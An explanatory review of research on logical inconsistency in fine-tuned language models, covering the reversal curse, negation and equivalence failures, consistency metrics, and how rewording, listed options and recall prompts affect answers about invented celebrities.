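# Can prompting repair logical inconsistency in fine-tuned language models?

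## Fine-tuning, prompts and what logical consistency requires

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer a question correctly and then contradict that answer when the question is reworded. They can also learn a new fact in training and still fail on questions about what plainly follows from it. Developers can respond by training the model further or by changing the prompt, the text they give it. Changing the prompt is much cheaper, and people without access to the model's internals can do it too. It is less clear how much of the inconsistency this removes, partly because researchers mean several different things by inconsistency and by removing it.

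The standard example comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The trained models often answer correctly when asked who Daphne Barrington is, but do no better than chance when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time".

### What training changes and what a prompt changes

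A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The model's weights are the numbers that determine this computation, and a large model has billions of them. Initial training uses an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights step by step to make the token that comes next in the text more probable.

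Let P_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to a continuation y after a text x. Training changes θ, while prompting changes only x.

This suggests why a model trained on the sentence about Daphne Barrington may fail the reversed question. A training sentence that opens with her name raises the probability of "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" after "Daphne Barrington". The reversed question depends on the probability of "Daphne Barrington" after a mention of the film, which the training step does not directly adjust, even though the two statements are logically equivalent. Berglund and colleagues caution that models learn to predict what people would write, so a missing answer does not strictly prove that the weights hold no trace of the reversed fact.

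Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example texts or answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to reproduce them. Low-rank fine-tuning, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. For the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, this can cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. All three methods change how the model processes every later prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after initial training, which include fine-tuning.

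A prompt is the text that the model receives at the time of use, including the question and any instructions, examples or documents that come with it. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it can strongly influence the output because every next-token probability depends on it. Suppose a user pastes the sentence about Daphne Barrington above the question of who directed the film. The model can then take the answer from the prompt, and even small versions of GPT-3 reversed such facts almost without error in this setting. In-context learning is the term for this use of facts or examples in the prompt. "Prompt tuning", despite its name, is a form of training, since it searches for a string of numbers to place before the text. Berglund and colleagues found that a model tuned this way also failed on reversals.

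Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps affect the answer because each token the model writes becomes part of x for the tokens that follow. The model can therefore write out a fact stored in its weights and then use it much as it would use a fact the user had typed.

Many recent models write long reasoning without being asked, because their developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning. The literature does not always distinguish this trained reasoning from reasoning requested in a prompt. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use "thinking" for both. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, test a step-by-step prompt on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the model's built-in reasoning setting as separate conditions. The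 distinction matters for repair because trained reasoning comes from changed weights, so a gain from switching it on is not evidence of what prompting can do. Asking for steps may also add little when a model has already been trained to reason. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that a "think step by step" cue raised the fact recall of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions.

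There is a limit to what prompting can draw out of a model. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states that step-by-step methods help a model manipulate evidence that is already available, but do not guarantee that a model that learned a fact in one direction can retrieve it from its weights when asked in the other.

Calderon and colleagues tried to separate storage from recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it from the preceding text of its Wikipedia article, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test, yet without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. A better prompt could help with facts like these because they are already in the weights. But the models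 had seen them in initial training, quite possibly in many documents and in both orders, and it would be rash to assume the same of an invented film director whom a model has seen only in sentences that put the name before the description.

### Two failures that often share a name

The Daphne Barrington case is an unlearned consequence: a statement that follows from the fine-tuning data but that the fine-tuned model does not produce or accept. Reversal is the simplest kind. Another is the syllogism, where two general statements yield a third. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested it with nonsense words, so that a model could not fall back on what it had learned before. If "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", then gruds are rony. (With the real words restored, dogs are mammals, mammals are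 warm-blooded, and so dogs are warm-blooded.)

A model may also have to combine two particular facts. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The answer, Camilo José Cela, depends on the year 1989, which the question doesn't mention. This is a two-hop question, and the unstated middle item is called the bridge entity. Evans calls it out-of-context reasoning when the model answers at once, with no written steps, because any combining of facts doesn't appear in the text. If another training sentence said that "A Journey Through Time" won a prize at Venice, a question about which festival honoured Daphne Barrington's film would require both that sentence and the one linking her to the film.

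The other failure is giving different answers to logically equivalent questions. In Gu and Chen's example, a model answers yes to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" but no to the same question with two negations added, which cancel out. Another of their question families starts from the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet. One version restates the rule as its contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, it is not raining), which is logically equivalent, so every answer should stay the same.

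Single negations also cause errors. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested a range of models on questions and then on negated versions that required a different answer. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 28.9–62.6% of cases. When it did change, the new answer nearly always belonged to the right category, so the models were not just answering at random.

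A set of answers is logically consistent if the answers can all be true together and respect negation (exactly one of a statement and its denial is true), equivalence and implication. Researchers score these requirements in several ways. A consistent model can still be wrong, since it may give the same false answer under every wording. A model can also miss a consequence of what it has learned without contradicting itself. For example, a model that says Daphne Barrington directed a film, but answers "I don't know" when asked who directed it, has failed to make the connection. It would contradict itself if it named someone else as the sole director.

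In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) make a similar distinction. They class failures to reverse or combine facts as fundamental, and drops in performance after a logic-preserving rewrite as failures of robustness, though they allow that fundamental weaknesses often surface as robustness problems. The distinction is not sharp, since a reversed question is itself an equivalent form of the original. In the cats and mammals example, the premises are either in the question or common knowledge and the model has trouble handling the negations, whereas in the Daphne Barrington example it lacks the link from the film to the name.

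The two sets of results also support different claims about fine-tuning. In the reversal and syllogism experiments, the researchers wrote the facts and fine-tuned the models themselves, so they know what the fine-tuning data contained. Gu and Chen tested commercial models, which companies had fine-tuned on undisclosed data. Gu and Chen's results show inconsistency in fine-tuned models but cannot show that fine-tuning caused it.

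### The prompt changes on trial

Researchers have tried six main kinds of change, often in combination. The table shows each one applied to the question of who directed "A Journey Through Time".

| Change to the prompt | What it might look like here | What it adds to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, or a new question format | "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is called …" in place of a question | No new information |
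| Listing options | The question followed by four names, one of them Daphne Barrington | The right name, among wrong ones |
| Asking for recall first | An instruction to write down the relevant fact before answering | Whatever fact the model then writes, true or false |
| Asking for written steps | An instruction to think step by step | The model's own intermediate statements |
| Stating logical rules | "If X is the director of Y, then the director of Y is X" | A rule, but no name |
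| Supplying the facts | The original training sentence, placed above the question | Everything the answer needs |

Requests for recall and requests for steps have different aims. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, told models to "first recall and write down the most relevant fact you know". Gu and Chen's wording was "Think step by step about the logical structure of the problem", which directs the model to the form of the question without mentioning memory. One would expect the recall request to suit an unlearned consequence and the request for logical steps to suit a double negation. With either request, a model can write down a false fact and then rely on it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that invented facts in the reasoning made an invented final answer more likely.

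How to interpret a correct answer depends on the right-hand column of the table. If the model names Daphne Barrington when the question has only been reworded, the name came from the weights. If it picks her from four options, it either recognised the name or guessed, and a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. If the training sentence appears above the question, the model can answer by reading it, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of what fine-tuning stored.

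### Four senses of "repair"

The weakest claim is that prompting corrects one particular answer. For example, after someone adds an instruction, the model says that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". That may be all that matters to a user with one question.

A stronger claim is that prompting makes the whole set of answers consistent. Under the same instruction, the model would also have to accept the statement that the film's director is Daphne Barrington, and reject the statements that she did not direct it or that someone else did. Fixing one answer does not ensure this, and can create a contradiction if the related answers don't change.

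If the gain carries over to new facts, an instruction refined on Daphne Barrington should also work for people and films that weren't used to refine it. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) set a good standard for testing this in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, although they studied trained reasoning. They taught a model two sets of facts, used only one set in the subsequent reinforcement learning, and then asked about the other. The improvement carried over, but on pure reversals the model stayed well below what it achieved with the facts in its prompt. Pasting the relevant sentence into the prompt does badly by this standard, because the sentence about Daphne Barrington doesn't help with the next director, and whoever writes the prompt must already know which fact to paste.

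The most demanding claim is that the model answers correctly without the special prompt. Prompting alone cannot achieve this, because it leaves the model's weights θ unchanged. Let q be the plain question, c the added text and y the answer. Prompting replaces P_θ(y | q) with P_θ(y | c, q), but P_θ(y | q) itself stays the same, so anyone who asks the plain question gets the old behaviour, apart from the usual random variation in token sampling. If a company silently inserts c into every conversation, its customers may never see the failure, but it returns when c is removed.

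Changing the plain answer requires changing the weights. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* by changing the recipe for the fine-tuning data, which raised the accuracy of a model with one billion weights on reversals from near zero to 50%. Prompts can still help produce the fine-tuning data. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to write out what followed from its training documents, then added those inferences to the data. Chaudhry and colleagues prompted a second model with a description of good recall habits, such as proposing an answer and then checking it, to get worked examples. They then trained the first model only on the examples that ended in a correct answer.

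## How logical consistency is measured

A prompt can improve one measure of consistency without changing another. Whether prompting counts as repairing a model therefore depends on which logical rules the researchers tested and how they counted violations.

### The rules

Let p, q and r be statements that a model can accept or reject. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The formula p → q means "if p, then q", p ↔ q means that p and q are both true or both false, and p ⊕ q means that exactly one of them is true.

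| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p ⊕ ¬p | Exactly one of "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open" is true |
| Double negation | p ↔ ¬¬p | "The shop is open" and "it is not the case that the shop is not open" |
| Contrapositive | (p → q) ↔ (¬q → ¬p) | "If it is a square, it has four sides" and "if it does not have four sides, it is not a square" |
| De Morgan | ¬(p ∧ q) ↔ (¬p ∨ ¬q) | "Ana did not order both soup and salad" and "Ana went without soup or without salad, or both" |
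| Implication | p → q | If a poodle is a dog, a poodle is an animal |
| Transitivity | ((p → q) ∧ (q → r)) → (p → r) | Poodles are dogs and dogs are animals, so poodles are animals |

Double negation, the contrapositive and De Morgan's laws are all equivalences, whereas implication runs in only one direction. A model violates p → q only if it accepts p and rejects q. A model that rejects p cannot violate the rule, so one that rejected every statement would never violate an implication.

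The word "not" is used more loosely in everyday language than the negation symbol is in logic. If a railway timetable lists no train at 3 a.m., most people conclude that there isn't one, although this isn't written in the timetable. *Not What You Meant* (2026) introduced a generator of tests for this "default negation". The tests check whether models apply the specified reading of "not". If a test doesn't specify the reading, it may mark a sensible answer as a contradiction.

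### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference answers. The inconsistency rate ignores the reference answers and compares the model with itself. Suppose there are N items, each with an original question x and an equivalent version x′, and let f(x) be the model's answer. Then:

inconsistency rate = (number of items where f(x) ≠ f(x′)) / N

Two models with the same accuracy can have very different inconsistency rates. If rewording 100 questions turns 12 right answers wrong and 11 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only one point, but the inconsistency rate is 23%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for using averages that hide such changes. The changes are common even with ordinary paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions,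 each worded six ways, and found that individual models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions.

Gu and Chen use family consistency, a measure that also takes correctness into account. A family is a base question and its reformulations, and it counts as consistent only if the model answers every version correctly.

Suppose each family has five versions and a model answers each version correctly 98% of the time. If the model gets all five versions wrong whenever it gets one wrong, 2% of families fail and family consistency is 98%. If the errors are independent, family consistency is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. If no two errors fall in the same family, 10% of families (5 × 2%) contain an error and family consistency is 90%. Accuracy is 98% in all three cases, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how consistent the model is. With yes/no questions, the model in the first case never contradicts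 itself, because its answers within a family are either all right or all wrong.

The same arithmetic can be used to check published results. Family consistency is at least 100% minus the sum of the error rates on the individual versions of a question. Gu and Chen report that GPT-5.4-mini reached 98.9% accuracy on base questions but only 60.3% family consistency. If it had scored 98.9% on all five versions, its family consistency would have been at least 94.5%. Most of the gap must therefore come from lower accuracy on the reformulations, which base accuracy does not measure.

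A model can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a model that answers yes to every question has an inconsistency rate of zero on equivalent questions. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) defines paraphrase consistency as the share of wordings that receive the model's most common answer, and explicitly distinguishes it from factual accuracy.

### Disagreement on identical input

Models that sample their answers often give different ones to the same question. If a model answers yes to a question 90% of the time, two runs of that question will give different answers in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. If it also answers yes to a reworded version 90% of the time, the inconsistency rate between the two wordings will also be 18%, even though the rewording had no effect.

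Turning sampling off reduces this noise but may not remove it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that a commercial service processes requests in batches and may send successive requests to different processors, both of which can change the computed probabilities slightly. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which outputs varied under settings that should have made them repeatable.

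Researchers need to ask the identical question more than once and compare how often the answers differ between runs with how often they differ between wordings. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 2.6% disagreement between runs for Qwen3-Next-80B, against about 19% between two logically equivalent rewrites, a difference far too large to be explained by noise. A trial of prompts arguably needs this baseline for each prompt separately, because asking for written steps makes the model sample much more text before it answers, which could make its answers more or less stable.

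When models state probabilities instead of answering yes or no, the noise takes another form. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked small models for the probability of an event five times and averaged the replies. They then asked again inside a decision problem that gave the costs of each kind of mistake. The costs are no evidence about the event, so the probability should stay put. But a single reply will differ from an average of five by chance alone, and the expected size of that difference is:

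noise floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_C is the spread of replies to the decision prompt and σ_A is the spread of replies to the plain prompt. If both are 5 percentage points, the floor is about 4.4 points. Yamin and colleagues then subtract the square of the floor from the square of the average shift and take the square root to get the excess. An average shift of 6 points would give an excess of about 4.1 points.

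### Facts added by fine-tuning

Experiments with invented facts, in which the researchers know the fine-tuning data, make it possible to measure unlearned consequences directly:

gap = accuracy on recall questions − accuracy on held-out consequences

Recall questions ask for a fact in the form the model saw in training. Held-out consequences follow from the training facts but do not appear in the training text. Comparing the two fits a practical definition of belief from *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021). Under that definition, a system believes that eagles are birds if it answers yes to different wordings of the question and also gets the implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs.

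If a fine-tuned model names the right film for 90 of 100 invented directors, such as Daphne Barrington, but the right director for only 12 of the films, the gap between the two accuracies is 78 percentage points. A model that learned nothing would have a gap of zero, so both accuracies need to appear alongside the gap. It also helps to count only facts that the model can recall, because a model that misses a consequence of a fact it never learned has not failed at inference. For a two-hop question, that means checking that the model can recall both facts.

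This is the only measure that ties a failure to particular fine-tuning data, but it can also mislead. Experimenters often write invented facts in a few fixed sentence patterns, so a model may fail because the question looks unfamiliar. Grading by exact match can also reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

### Rule sets, from sentence pairs to BeliefBank

*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) measures how often models break logical rules. The models read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. If "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", and that sentence contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", then the train sentence must contradict the lunch sentence. A fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, scored about 90% on the standard test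 but broke this rule in about 46% of the sentence triples where it applied.

Li and colleagues defined two violation rates:

ρ = examples that break a rule / all examples

τ = examples that break a rule / examples where the rule's condition holds

The measured rate of inconsistency depends heavily on the denominator. Contradiction is symmetric, so a model that predicts it for a pair of sentences should still predict it when they are swapped. One version of BERT broke this rule on 18.6% of all pairs (ρ), but on 60.3% of the pairs where it predicted a contradiction in at least one order (τ). A model can lower ρ just by predicting fewer contradictions, so τ is the safer measure for implications.

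In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers did not teach the models this kind of consistency. A BERT trained on two standard datasets still had a transitivity τ of 14.8% when it was trained on all the labelled examples instead of 5% of them. Violations fell sharply when Li and colleagues converted the rules into penalties and trained on those.

Kassner and colleagues applied τ to general knowledge and defined consistency as 1 − τ. Their dataset has 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and 12,525 true or false statements about 85 animals and plants. They tested Macaw, a model fine-tuned on about 400,000 question–answer pairs, and found it about 72% consistent. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but also many false ones, including "A poodle is a bathroom."

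They then tried two repairs that left the model's weights unchanged. One was a program that flipped the model's answers to satisfy as many rules as possible, giving more weight to confident answers. Consistency rose to 96%, and the F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed truths and accepted falsehoods, rose from 69 to 86. But in making the answers more consistent, the program also changed a correct answer to the false "a rat is a cat", because rats catch mice and have tails.

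The other repair was a prompt that reminded the model of its earlier answers. Reminding it of randomly chosen answers about the same animal raised F1 from 69.3 to 77.8 but left consistency at about 72%. Choosing answers relevant to the question raised F1 to 79.5 and consistency to 81%. This is early evidence that a prompt can make answers more consistent, though Kassner and colleagues chose the relevant answers using the same rules they later used for scoring. A user without a list of those rules could not directly copy this method.

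### Rules applied to probabilities

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the model was to giving the other answer. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbCT, a test suite that applies logical rules to the model's next-token probabilities. To test the rule that a golden retriever is a mammal if it is a dog, ProbCT uses the probabilities of "dog" and "mammal" after "A golden retriever is a".

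Raw probabilities would be misleading because many words can sensibly complete a sentence. A small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", though the sentence is true. Richardson and colleagues rescale each probability according to the number of plausible continuations. This raises the probability of "airplane" to 0.58, compared with a rescaled 0.001 after "A computer is an".

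Let a and b be the rescaled probabilities of p and q. Treating them as independent, the probability that each rule holds is:

P(p → q) = 1 − a(1 − b)

P(p ⊕ q) = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Some rules are easy to satisfy by luck. With a = b = 0.5, an implication holds with probability 0.75 and an exclusive "or" with probability 0.5. If P₀ is this chance level, the corrected score is:

score = (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

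A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If a model gives the premise a probability of a = 0.9 and the conclusion b = 0.6, the implication holds with probability 0.64, for a score of −0.44. If a drops to 0.1 and b stays at 0.6, the score rises to 0.84. As with ρ, a model can therefore score well just by giving the premise a low probability.

Richardson and colleagues ran ProbCT on 12 models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. On negation, the models beat chance on only 16–23% of examples. On transitivity, larger models did worse, with the share falling from 81% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 40% for the largest. The larger models tended to assign higher probability to the specific premise ("dog") than to the broader conclusion ("mammal"). Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, and the warning seems right. People call a golden retriever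 a dog far more often than a mammal, and next-token probabilities probably reflect that habit whatever the model could infer.

These were pre-trained models, so the results don't show how fine-tuning affects consistency. Running the suite on one model before and after fine-tuning would show whether the training moved its probabilities closer to the rules or further from them. ProbCT uses template sentences and single-token answers, so it would not detect a contradiction between two longer explanations.

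### Negation and probability words in 2026

The strength of *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* is that it tests open-ended answers. Its 105,048 examples include questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", with the negation expressed in four ways. A model fails if it still answers "Madrid". Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it, so better recall alone does not improve how a model handles negation.

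The study counts only questions that the model first answered correctly, so that lack of knowledge is not mistaken for inconsistency. This excludes a lot of data, because average accuracy on the original questions was between 32% and 54%, depending on the model. The negated questions are also odd, and a model may repeat some answers because it treats "not" as the user's mistake. That would be more a failure to follow the wording than a failure of logic.

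Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested language models on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir is probably going to be at the party, it follows that he might be there, but not that he is certain to be. Their 14,320 yes/no prompts vary the names, activities and question wording but keep the form of the inference fixed.

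Many of the 29 models leaned heavily towards one answer. Overall accuracy hides this, so Hasan and colleagues report a "competence floor":

floor = min(accuracy where yes is correct, accuracy where no is correct)

A model that always says "yes" has a floor of 0, and one that flips a coin has a floor of 0.5. Qwen3 0.6B was right 54.8% of the time, but its floor was 0.095 because it said "yes" to nearly everything. Only nine models exceeded 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. Trials of prompts would benefit from the same measure. If most correct answers on a test are "no", an added instruction may appear to improve a model's logic just by making it say "no" more often.

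The wording of the negation greatly affected some models' accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 17.5% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Hasan and colleagues note that the "not" versions can sound like requests for agreement. A hotel guest who asks "Is it not correct that breakfast is included?" is probably hoping for a yes, so part of this gap may reflect ordinary English usage. Hasan and colleagues graded only the first word of each answer and switched off trained reasoning where they could, so the results don't show how the same models would do if they wrote out their reasoning first.

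## How question format and listed options affect reversed facts

A fine-tuned model that fails an open reversed question may pick the right answer from a list, while a model that answers an open question correctly may fail when the same question comes with options. Both findings come from experiments on one set of invented celebrities, which Berglund and colleagues created and Lin and colleagues reused.

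### The original experiment

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent the people and divided them at random into three groups of 30. For one group, which included Daphne Barrington, every training sentence put the name before the description. For another, every sentence put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Facts about the last 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed. The training set had 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

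After fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts about description-first facts and the right description for 50% of prompts about name-first facts. Only exact matches counted, which is a harsher test for a long description than for a name. When the prompts reversed the training order, accuracy was 0.1% for description-first facts and 0% for name-first facts.

A model could score zero and still give the correct name a slightly higher probability than other names. Berglund and colleagues tested this by giving the models a description and comparing the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any run.

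Varying the learning rate and batch size, repeating the experiment on Llama-7B, and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents all failed to help models recall reversed facts. Another version of the task trained Llama models on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. The models followed more than 80% of these instructions when the question came first in training, but fewer than 7% when the answer came first.

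The experiment tested each fact with ten wordings, some of them questions and others sentence openings. None listed candidate names or asked the model to recall anything before answering. The results are good evidence that rewording alone doesn't fix failures on reversed facts, but the experiment didn't test other kinds of prompt.

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

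### Open questions and lists of four

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on the name-first and description-first groups. They asked about each person in both directions, once as an open question and once with four options. The wrong options came from the same group as the right one, so a model could not find the answer just by choosing the only name it had seen in training.

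These are the scores for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Order in training | Item the question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description (trained direction) | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Name (reversed) | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Name (trained direction) | 86.1 | 31.4 |
| Description first | Description (reversed) | 4.9 | 28.1 |

Listing answer options raised the score on reversed questions about people like Daphne Barrington from 2.7% to 78.3%. Guessing accounts for some of this gain. If the model guessed whenever it did not recognise the answer, it must have recognised about 71% of the names to score 78.3%. The open questions also gave partial credit for each matching word, but neither this difference in scoring nor guessing comes close to explaining the gap.

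For people like Uriah Hawthorne, whom the model had learned about description first, listing options lowered accuracy instead. The model could usually name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" without options, but it did little better than chance when it had to pick his name from four. With options, the direction of the question hardly mattered. Accuracy was high for facts that the model had learned name first, and close to 25% for facts that it had learned description first.

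The other five models showed the same pattern, as did two models with 70 billion weights. With listed options, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 3.3% to 65.7% on reversed questions about name-first facts, but fell from 95.8% to 26.7% on questions that asked it to name people from description-first facts. Lin and colleagues found a similar split with invented novels, where the models could use the options only if the training sentences put the title before the plot. General damage from fine-tuning is an unlikely cause, since the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

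### Recall that starts from names

Lin and colleagues propose that models tend to begin recall from a name whenever the prompt contains one. For example, a question might ask who directed "A Journey Through Time" and list Daphne Barrington among four options. The model can start from her name, recall the description that followed it in training, and compare that with the description in the question. It can do the same for the other three names. Each recall runs in the trained direction, from name to description, so the model never has to recall the director from the film.

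The same habit does not help with description-first facts. Asked an open question, the fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B-chat correctly named Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of the symphony "Abyssal Melodies". But when asked what it knew about Hawthorne, it described him as a meteorologist who had predicted a great storm. It had learned to recall the name from the symphony but not the reverse. Lin and colleagues then listed four names, with Hawthorne as option A, and told the model to recall a relevant fact before choosing. It wrote that Xavier Pendleton, option B, was the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and chose him.

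When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to match descriptions with listed names, 70–97% of the recalled facts had a name as their subject, depending on the model and the training order. They also tested the original chat models on 149 real celebrities whom all the models could identify from open questions. Even when the question supplied the description, 91–98% of the recalled facts had a name as their subject.

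The habit may come from the initial training data. In a sample of English Wikipedia sentences containing people's names, Lin and colleagues found that 76.9% had a name as the grammatical subject. They see a strong causal link, but the count shows only that an imbalance exists that could explain the habit. As they acknowledge, measuring its effect would require access to the full initial training data or training a model from scratch. They also tested a rival explanation, that names are easier starting points because they are short. The pattern remained when they gave the celebrities names of about 22 tokens, slightly longer than the descriptions.

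### What the recall prompt did to accuracy

The instruction to recall a fact first was mainly a way to observe how the models approached a question, but it also works as a trial of a prompt. These are the multiple-choice scores without and with it, in per cent:

| Model | Name-first facts, asked for the description | Name-first facts, asked for the name | Description-first facts, asked for the name |
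|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 65.3 → 97.3 | 64.8 → 56.5 | 26.8 → 42.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | 66.8 → 96.0 | 70.3 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 44.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.7 → 96.5 | 71.2 → 60.2 | 28.8 → 47.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.6 → 78.8 | 72.3 → 33.0 | 24.8 → 27.7 |

Lin and colleagues emphasise that scores remained higher for name-first facts than for description-first facts. The middle column matters more for repair. Asking for recall made all four models worse at the reversed question, by 8 to 39 percentage points, but it helped greatly when the facts were name-first and the question already contained the right name.

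A likely reason is that the model is instructed to state a single fact. If the question contains only one name, the model starts with that name and continues in the trained order, but if the question lists four, it has to choose one before comparing them all. Once it has written "Xavier Pendleton is", the easiest continuation is the description already in the question. An instruction to write down what it remembers about every listed person before choosing would fit the proposed mechanism better, but Lin and colleagues list only instructions to state one fact.

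The right-hand column fits their account less well. When LLaMA2-13B-chat had to name people from description-first facts, 89% of its recalled facts started from a name. If it had been right every time it started from the description and guessed the rest of the time, its accuracy would have been 11% plus a quarter of 89%, or about 33%. It scored 44%, so starting from a name must sometimes have led it to the right answer even for these facts.

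### Evidence from attention

The written facts might not reflect how a model chooses when it answers immediately. Lin and colleagues therefore looked at attention, the part of the model that controls how much the processing of one token draws on each earlier token. They calculated a saliency score for each pair of tokens in a layer:

I = |Σ_h A_h × ∂L/∂A_h|

Here A_h is the attention weight between the two tokens in attention head h (each layer has several heads), and L is the model's prediction error on the answer. The score is high when the weight is large and changing it slightly would noticeably change the error. Lin and colleagues averaged the scores over the tokens of each name and each description, then compared the highest-scoring name with the highest-scoring description.

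In the middle and later layers of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, names had more influence on the answer than descriptions. Taking the highest saliency score could favour whichever type of item the question lists four times, but names also scored higher when there was one name and four descriptions. This supports the idea that the models rely on names without being told to write anything down. The evidence is indirect, because saliency estimates the effect of small changes. Blocking attention to the names and checking whether the answers changed would be a stronger test.

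### Longer training and practice questions

Lin and colleagues trained models on the description-first facts for 20 passes through the data instead of 3, but the models' multiple-choice scores stayed near chance. This suggests that incomplete learning is not the cause.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the multiple-choice format directly. They added training data about another group of invented people, again giving each description before the name, with multiple-choice questions and correct answers. The models improved on newly worded questions about this group but still did little better than chance on the original group. Adding written recall steps to the practice answers did not change this, although the models had to answer the test questions without writing out any steps.

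A different training objective had a more interesting effect. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, trained models to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Two Llama models went from 0% to about 70% on open reversed questions about the name-first celebrities, but improved very little on reversals of description-first facts. (Even where such training works, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models store the two directions as separate entries.)

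When Lin and colleagues applied this method to LLaMA2-7B-chat, the model scored 92.1% on open reversed questions about name-first facts, but only 55.2% when the same questions came with options. Its multiple-choice scores on description-first facts stayed at about 25%. So listing options can lower accuracy even on reversed questions that a model has learned to answer without them.

### Whether options repair the reversal

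It is tempting to conclude that a model that picks Daphne Barrington from a list had learned the reversed fact all along. Bayes' rule shows why this doesn't follow. Let d be the description and n a name:

P(n | d) = P(d | n) × P(n) / Σ P(d | n′) × P(n′)

The sum runs over all the candidate names n′. If the four listed names are equally likely to begin with, the best choice is the one with the highest P(d | n), the probability of the description given the name. Name-first training raises this probability, so a model could answer correctly from the list without any stored link from the film to the director. Nobody has shown that these models carry out this calculation.

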